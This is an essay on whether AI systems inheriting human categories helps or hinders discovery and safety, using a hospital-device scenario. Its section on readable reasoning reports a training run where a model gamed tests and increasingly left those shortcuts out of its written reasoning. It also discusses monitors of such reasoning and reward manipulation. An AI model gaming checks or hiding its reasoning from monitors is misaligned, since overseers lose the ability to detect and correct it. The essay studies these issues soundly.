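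In "Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently" (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues showed models examples of labeled text with the labels reversed, so that a delighted film review was marked "negative" and a hostile one "positive", then asked the models to label a new review. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, while the largest gave the reversed label more often than not. Further training to follow instructions strengthened the inherited habit in this case, making models more likely to keep the usual meanings.

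A second paper from 2023, "The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail" by Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and colleagues, seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In Python, "len" returns the length of something and "print" displays it, but a program can begin with a line that swaps the two names. When models continued such programs, they usually wrote code as if the names still had their ordinary meanings. In some model families, the larger models were more confident in the wrong answer.

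The two results may be compatible. Wei's prompts contained many examples of the new usage, while the programs contained one line making the exchange and no examples. A learner with a strong expectation could reasonably need more than one line to drop it, although a competent programmer would need only one.

These models are now old. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, which removed familiar names instead of exchanging them. The experimenters asked an open model with 20 billion parameters to identify which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was Einstein's account of fast-moving bodies and Lorentz's ether theory. They used three historical episodes and two invented ones, and ran each twelve times.

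| Episode | Usual names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or the ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two made-up episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All episodes | 87% | 48% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model did well with the names and no better than chance without them. Relativity was the exception because its formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

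The experimenters conclude that the model succeeds when it can recognise the episode. That explains the relativity result but not the made-up episodes, which the model could not have read about and where its score fell the most. Ordinary words carry information that a scientist would also use. If someone replaced "dust" and "crystal" with meaningless codes, a physicist might also struggle to tell which explanation changed the theory and which added an ingredient. The model clearly depends on inherited words, but the test cannot show how much of that dependence is a fault. It also covers only one fairly small model, with 60 trials in each condition.

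Exchanging labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for reviews, is also limited as a test of Goodman's problem because it renames the groups without changing what belongs to them. Naturalists who stopped classifying whales as fish had to change the groups themselves. A closer test would give the model examples that use familiar words to group things in a new way, then ask about a case that the old and new groupings treat differently.

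### Training text that leaves room for new answers

The composition of the training data may also affect how readily a model goes beyond it. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, start from an old statistical result. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 30 of them were the only one seen of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 30%. Many single sightings therefore suggest that many species remain unseen.

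They call a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data a *monofact*, and write *μ* for the number of monofacts divided by the size of the data set. A model whose probabilities match reality should then produce unfamiliar statements at a rate of about *μ*. Some will be discoveries and others false. With a large data set, the expected share of discoveries lies between two limits:

*α*(1 − *ρ*)*μ* ≤ discoveries ≤ *βμ*

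Here *α* and *β* are the lowest and highest chances that a plausible new candidate is true, and *ρ* is the fraction of the model's unfamiliar statements that are not plausible. If *μ* is 40%, *α* is 10%, and *β* and *ρ* are both 50%, between 2% and 20% of the model's statements should be discoveries. The model makes errors along with these discoveries, with one false statement per discovery when each plausible candidate has an even chance of being true, and nine when the chance is one in ten.

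To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues gave two open models a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure, and asked for the exact formula of a material. They trained the models on a database from November 2024 and tested them on formulas that first appeared in it between then and September 2025. They built training sets of equal size but varied the share of element combinations that occurred only once (monofacts) from none to all. More monofacts led to more correct formulas in both models. They also led to more correct answers in a second task, in which the models had to find the change to a piece of DNA that would give it a specified activity.

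In another version, every training set had 10,000 examples drawn from the same 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still increased with the number of combinations that occurred only once, so variety alone did not explain the effect. But training three or five times on the same examples removed the trend. False statements increased along with discoveries when the researchers tested the model on unseen materials from the same database as its training set.

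This suggests that inherited text could make a model conservative even if none of the text's categories were mistaken. A model trained on many examples of every group has little basis for predicting a new one, while a model trained on many single cases predicts that new groups will keep appearing. But the models proposed new formulas using known elements and new edits using the four familiar DNA bases. They did not have to change those vocabularies, so the result concerns new members of old categories.

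### A test that would separate the causes

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, alongside historical tests like Hla's. An invented world has no literature that could leak the answer, and its makers know what that answer is. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses a related design, with plans registered in advance so that researchers could not choose a favourable measure afterwards.

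Such a world could be built around a category like jade, with two minerals that look alike but differ inside. Researchers would write two bodies of text of equal length that report the same measurements. In the first, people use one name for both minerals and regularly predict the properties of some pieces from others. In the second, people only report what they measured on each numbered piece. The researchers would train two identical models, one on each text, and then show both models new measurements on which the minerals differ. After each measurement, they would ask the models to predict a property that nobody in that world has measured.

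Experiments can count how many disagreements a model needs before it doubts an inherited category, and the Bayesian learner that reconsidered "fish" offers a comparison. Each disagreement divided its odds that the grouping was reliable by ten. If it starts at 50% confidence, one disagreement lowers that to 9%. If a long record has raised its starting confidence to 99%, reaching 9% takes three. The inherited category would then delay the learner by two observations, which any sensible learner would accept, but a model that needed thirty would have a real problem.

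Further versions of the experiment could vary one thing at a time:

| Change to the experiment | Cause it would point to if predictions improve |
|---|---|
| Remove the shared name and the old predictions, but keep the measurements | Inherited categories |
| Train larger models on the same text | Small size |
| Correct transcription errors or add more text of the same kind | Poor data |
| Let the models request new measurements | Missing experiments |

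Comparing Talkie with its modern twin cannot isolate the effect of inherited categories, because their training texts also differ in facts, style and print quality. The invented text would also let researchers score predictions directly, without using a modern model as a judge.

The causes may interact, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several model sizes. Wei's experiments with reversed labels suggest that larger models can more easily set aside an old habit when they have enough examples, while the experiments with swapped Python names suggest that some habits grow stronger with size. If the delay shrinks as models grow, inherited categories are mainly a problem for small models. If the delay lengthens, the pessimists would have evidence that more capable models could find it harder to abandon a bad category.

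## Do inherited categories make AI safer?

A model that needed thirty failed predictions before revising an inherited category would be bad at science. But the people who instruct it use the same category, so they might find its behaviour easier to predict than that of a model that revised it sooner.

Inherited categories may make AI systems safer for three main reasons. A system that groups things as people do should extend an instruction to new cases the way its author meant. If it also reasons in those categories, people can read and check its reasoning. And if it is slow to adopt strange predicates, it should make fewer strange predictions.

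### An instruction and a case nobody considered

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system manage its medical devices under the instruction "do not harm patients". The person who wrote this was thinking of people on the wards. Engineers tested the system on 500 cases, all involving people on the wards, and it protected them every time. Later the hospital starts lending out insulin pumps that it can adjust over the internet. The system is due to install an update that will stop every pump for six hours, long enough to be dangerous for someone with type 1 diabetes. A woman who went home last week is using one of the pumps.

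Two predicates, "person in the hospital's care" and "person on a ward", fit all 500 test cases, but only the first applies to the woman at home. Like "green" and "grue" before *t*, they match on every case examined so far but differ on the next. Any human reader would readily know which one the author meant. A model that learned the word "patient" from human writing would probably extend it in the same way, but a system that had learned only from the 500 cases would have no reason to. The hospital could add pumps to the instruction, but it cannot list every future device.

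For this purpose, it hardly matters whether "patient" matches a division in nature. Hospitals partly decide who counts as a patient, so the word is more like Boyd's "fish fork" than "gene". The woman is safe if the system and the author apply the word to the same people.

Most of the direct evidence on whether such agreement helps comes from image models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, started with a calculation. A teacher describes a new object to a student only by answering questions of the form "is it more like this or more like that?" If the two disagree about such comparisons with probability *ε*, each answer gives the student this many bits of useful information:

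1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

With 10% disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a student who always agrees with the teacher. With 30% it needs 8.4 times as many, and with 50% no number of answers is enough. With 90% it again needs only 1.9 times as many, because a student who knows that most of the answers are reversed can reverse them back. Learning from a few examples should therefore be easiest for models that group things very much as people do or very differently, and hardest for those in between.

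Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern in 491 image models by comparing them with more than 425,000 human judgments of similarity. By one measure of likeness, the five most human-like models correctly labelled 60% of a set of photographs that fool most models, compared with 10% for the five in the middle and 31% for the five least human-like. A different measure gave 45%, 18% and 30%. The relationship held after they allowed for each model's performance on ordinary photographs, but the models also differed in size and design, so how they grouped things may not fully explain it.

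Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, compared each model before and after extra training. They used 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people who had picked the odd one out of three pictured objects. They trained one model to imitate these choices, used it to judge ten million new sets of three photographs, and trained other models on its judgments. Before this training, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them with other animals.

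The researchers then gave the models a single labelled example of each class, using ten sets of images. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Every model also did better, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on the photographs that most models misclassify.

People chose the labels in all these tests, so a model that groups things as people do has a built-in advantage. The hospital wants the answer people would give, so this isn't the serious flaw it would be in a test of whether human categories match nature. A bigger limitation is that none of these models had to follow an instruction, and people agree much more about what a lizard is than about what counts as harm.

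Models may also resemble people without copying them. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that image models with very different designs and training learn a shared set of features, and that these features best match activity in the human brain. Some agreement between models and people may therefore come from the images themselves, as Quine and Boyd would expect. But a model has to learn from people that the woman with the pump is still a patient, because it cannot learn this from images.

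### Shared categories carry shared mistakes

The hospital's system would also inherit people's views about what counts as harm, and those have changed. In 1900 many doctors thought it cruel to tell people that they had cancer. As late as 1961, 90% of the doctors in Donald Oken's survey at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell the patient. In a repeat of the survey that Dennis Novack and colleagues published in 1979, 97% preferred to do so.

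A model trained only on text from before 1900 and told not to harm patients would probably hide the diagnosis. A doctor of the time would have meant the instruction that way and could have predicted the model's behavior, but the patient would still lose the chance to make plans. Today's categories presumably contain similar mistakes, and some known ones, such as the false claims about race and kidneys, have persisted in models after doctors corrected them.

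Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, connect this problem to Goodman's riddle. They imagine a company that trains a hiring system on twenty years of decisions biased against women. The simplest pattern in the records is that women do worse, so the system projects it. A fairer system might have to choose a more complicated hypothesis, such as that the records reflect past discrimination. Deng and Varzi compare this to a world in which emeralds really are grue.

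"Hiding a diagnosis is kind if it happens before 1970, and wrong otherwise" has the same form as the definition of grue, so a learner that avoids predicates of that form would resist this moral reform. But the people who changed medical practice pointed out that patients wanted to know and could use the information; they did not appeal to a date. The hiring example also involves a more ordinary error, because a record of who was hired does not show how well the rejected applicants would have worked.

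Shared mistakes also make human checking less effective. Suppose a system makes 50 errors and a reviewer normally misses one in ten. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, five errors get through. But if ten of the 50 errors come from a bad category that the reviewer also trusts, the reviewer misses all ten and four of the other 40, so 14 get through. A reviewer with different categories would catch more, but might find the system's decisions harder to understand.

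A defender can reply that a system can be safe without being morally better than its authors, as long as they can correct it when they change their minds. That seems right, but sharing the system's categories does not guarantee that they can retrain or overrule it.

### Reasoning that people can read

Reasoning models write out their working before they act, which gives people a chance to catch a mistake early. If the hospital's system wrote "she has gone home, so the instruction no longer covers her", a nurse could stop the update. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a second model can detect cheating on programming tasks far better when it reads this working than when it sees only the actions and results, even if it is weaker than the model it monitors.

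This works only if the written reasoning reflects what produces the answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, that weakened this connection. During the run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem, also reached the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

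If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. The number mentioned fell from 89 to 80, so someone who watched only for the telltale words would have thought the problem was shrinking. In the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google adds that mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

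At the end, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its written reasoning, so reading it was useful. But a model can write in human terms while something else determines its answer, so researchers also try to read its internal workings.

A language model contains many small computing units called neurons, each of which produces a positive or negative number in response to a piece of text. Researchers had long thought that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. In 2023 a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, who had started that project, argued for a very different view. Treating each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B:

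- about 90% have one main job, such as responding to mentions of the Titanic;
- about 7% have two related jobs;
- 2–4% do something that nobody yet understands.

Cammarata describes these audits as preliminary and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses are included. Two other studies had similar results. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. A model given only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

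Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether this helps with safety. Neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. This suggests readable neurons could reveal some of what a model's written reasoning leaves out.

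A model can be hard to follow even when its individual parts are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to predict text almost as well as the unmodified model. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. The study did not test the 90% estimate. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders do not know whether the results apply to leading companies' private models, although some of the results probably do.

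The descriptions are also in human words, which could hide the differences that matter for safety. Imagine a neuron that responds to nephrite but not to jadeite. "Jade" would seem a good description of it and would do well in a comparison with random text, since few random passages mention jade. Only passages about jadeite would expose the error. Similarly, a neuron labelled "patient" might respond only to people on a ward, and nobody would notice until the hospital began lending pumps to patients at home.

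### Predicates that people cannot see

Image models can make odd predictions when they rely on features that people do not use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that nobody could see the difference. An image model then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A system that used only features people can see would not have made that mistake, and a hospital would want the same protection for a system that reads X-rays.

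But some of these invisible features are useful. Buckner discusses a 2019 study in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained models only on altered images, and the models still classified ordinary photographs well. When the researchers removed the invisible features from the training images, models became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The features therefore carried information that helped models classify new images, rather than just random noise from one set.

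Buckner thinks this reopens Goodman's riddle. Even if natural selection shaped people's sense of similarity, as Quine held, it did so for the problems their ancestors faced, not for problems like predicting how proteins fold. A neural network may start from a different measure of similarity and find projectible predicates that no human would think of. A system limited to familiar features would miss them.

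Such a feature can be useful without belonging to the object. Buckner argues that it could instead be an *artifact*, something the method of observation adds in a regular way. Lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was coming from, but the camera produces it. Buckner used to get a visual migraine whenever he cycled through a certain forest on a sunny day. The jagged shapes he saw were a reliable sign that he was in the forest, but they were not part of it.

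He suggests checking whether networks with different designs find the same feature, and whether people can use it to change the outcome. Lens flare would fail the second test, because editing it out of a photograph does not dim the sun. More recently, *MAME* (2026) found that people and models agree well on the high-level features of images but process low-level ones differently, which suggests where to look for such features.

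A system that avoids strange predicates can still make mistakes with familiar ones. The collector who expected every piece of jade to have the density of nephrite made his mistake with a centuries-old word. Caution about new predicates also does more harm in some settings than in others. The Bayesian learner that started with a low prior on "mammal" relied on it only after repeated confirming observations. That delay is minor if each observation is a blood sample from a whale, but serious if each is a patient on the wrong treatment.

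### When a system learns better categories

People who want AI to make discoveries will not want it to keep its inherited categories forever. But if it replaces them, instructions given in the old categories may no longer make sense in the new ones. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what the world contains.

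In his example, an agent has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that predicts better, but in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent can no longer tell from its goal which states of the world are good.

de Blanc proposes translating the goal. The programmer gives each state of the old model a value, *U*. The agent then looks for a map *φ* from states of the new model to states of the old one, chosen so that the two models agree as closely as possible about what the agent will observe and what its actions will do. The value of a new state *s* is then *U*(*φ*(*s*)), or an average if the map gives several old states with different probabilities.

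He tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the map his program found and the values this map gives for the original goal. It also shows the values for a goal de Blanc did not consider, which is to stand in the second square from the left.

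| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives because the agent can see when it has reached an end. For the second goal, the middle square gets half the value, although nobody said it was half as good. de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also rejects the simpler idea of defining the goal by a reward signal, because the signal only stands in for what people want and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

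Now suppose the hospital's system replaces "patient" with a better predictor, a number for how strongly the hospital's actions affect each person's health. The woman with the pump has a high number. But everyone in town has some number, including neighbours who breathe the fumes from the hospital's generators, so the system has to decide who still counts as a patient. De Blanc's map matches the two models' predictions, but people also used "patient" to mark whom the hospital had a duty to look after, and better predictions do not show where that duty ends.

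People have faced the same problem. A dealer who learned that jade was two minerals still had to decide how to fill an order for "jade". Changing categories does not always cause trouble, though. Physicists who adopted quantum theory could heat their homes as before, because a thermometer works the same way under the old theory and the new one. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Even so, if an instruction is safe only because the system shares its author's categories, people have to recheck it whenever the system learns better ones.

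### Exploring new categories while acting on agreed ones

Inheriting human categories can make an AI system worse at science but safer, because it predicts well if its categories fit the world but understands instructions if they fit the speaker's. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give the example of a sixteenth-century alchemist who would learn little from watching a modern chemist do an experiment, because he groups substances in the wrong way. An AI with the alchemist's categories would have understood his requests but discovered very little chemistry. For problems such as protein folding and drug design, Sucholutsky and Griffiths say that a model should match the laws that govern the system, not the people studying it.

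A medical system has to meet both standards. It should use the hospital's definition of a patient, but predict a patient's blood sugar using whatever categories work. One solution is to let it use any category to make a prediction, as long as it states the prediction in agreed terms and people use those terms to choose the action.

Suppose the system finds an unnamed pattern in the pump data and uses it to flag 40 people as likely to have dangerously low blood sugar overnight. Doctors cannot see what the 40 have in common, but they can measure each person's blood sugar. If 30 of the 40 have low readings, compared with four of 40 people chosen at random, the doctors have good reason to take the warning seriously. They could then apply Buckner's checks by testing whether a differently designed network flags the same people and whether changing whatever produces the pattern prevents the low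 readings.

This works because people agree on what "low blood sugar" means and can measure it easily. It would be much harder with an outcome that takes twenty years to appear, or that people disagree about, such as whether a treatment leaves someone better off. Agreed definitions can also be wrong. A system restricted to what doctors called harm in 1900 would have kept hiding diagnoses from patients, however much it learned about cancer.

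When a new category makes an old instruction ambiguous, the system could take only actions that are acceptable on every reasonable translation, and ask people about the rest. An agent told to stand in the second square would choose square 2 and avoid the middle one. The hospital's system would keep the woman's pump running and ask about the generator fumes. But the more translations there are, the fewer actions satisfy all of them, and a system that has to ask about everything is of little use.

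The hospital also could not rely on the system's own account of which categories it was using, since Google's training run shows how much a model's written reasoning can differ from what it does. It would be safer to restrict what the system can do. The part that looks for new patterns could read the pump data but not adjust the pumps, and a doctor would have to approve a new category before it affected anyone's treatment. These restrictions would delay some good treatments, as testing new drugs already does.
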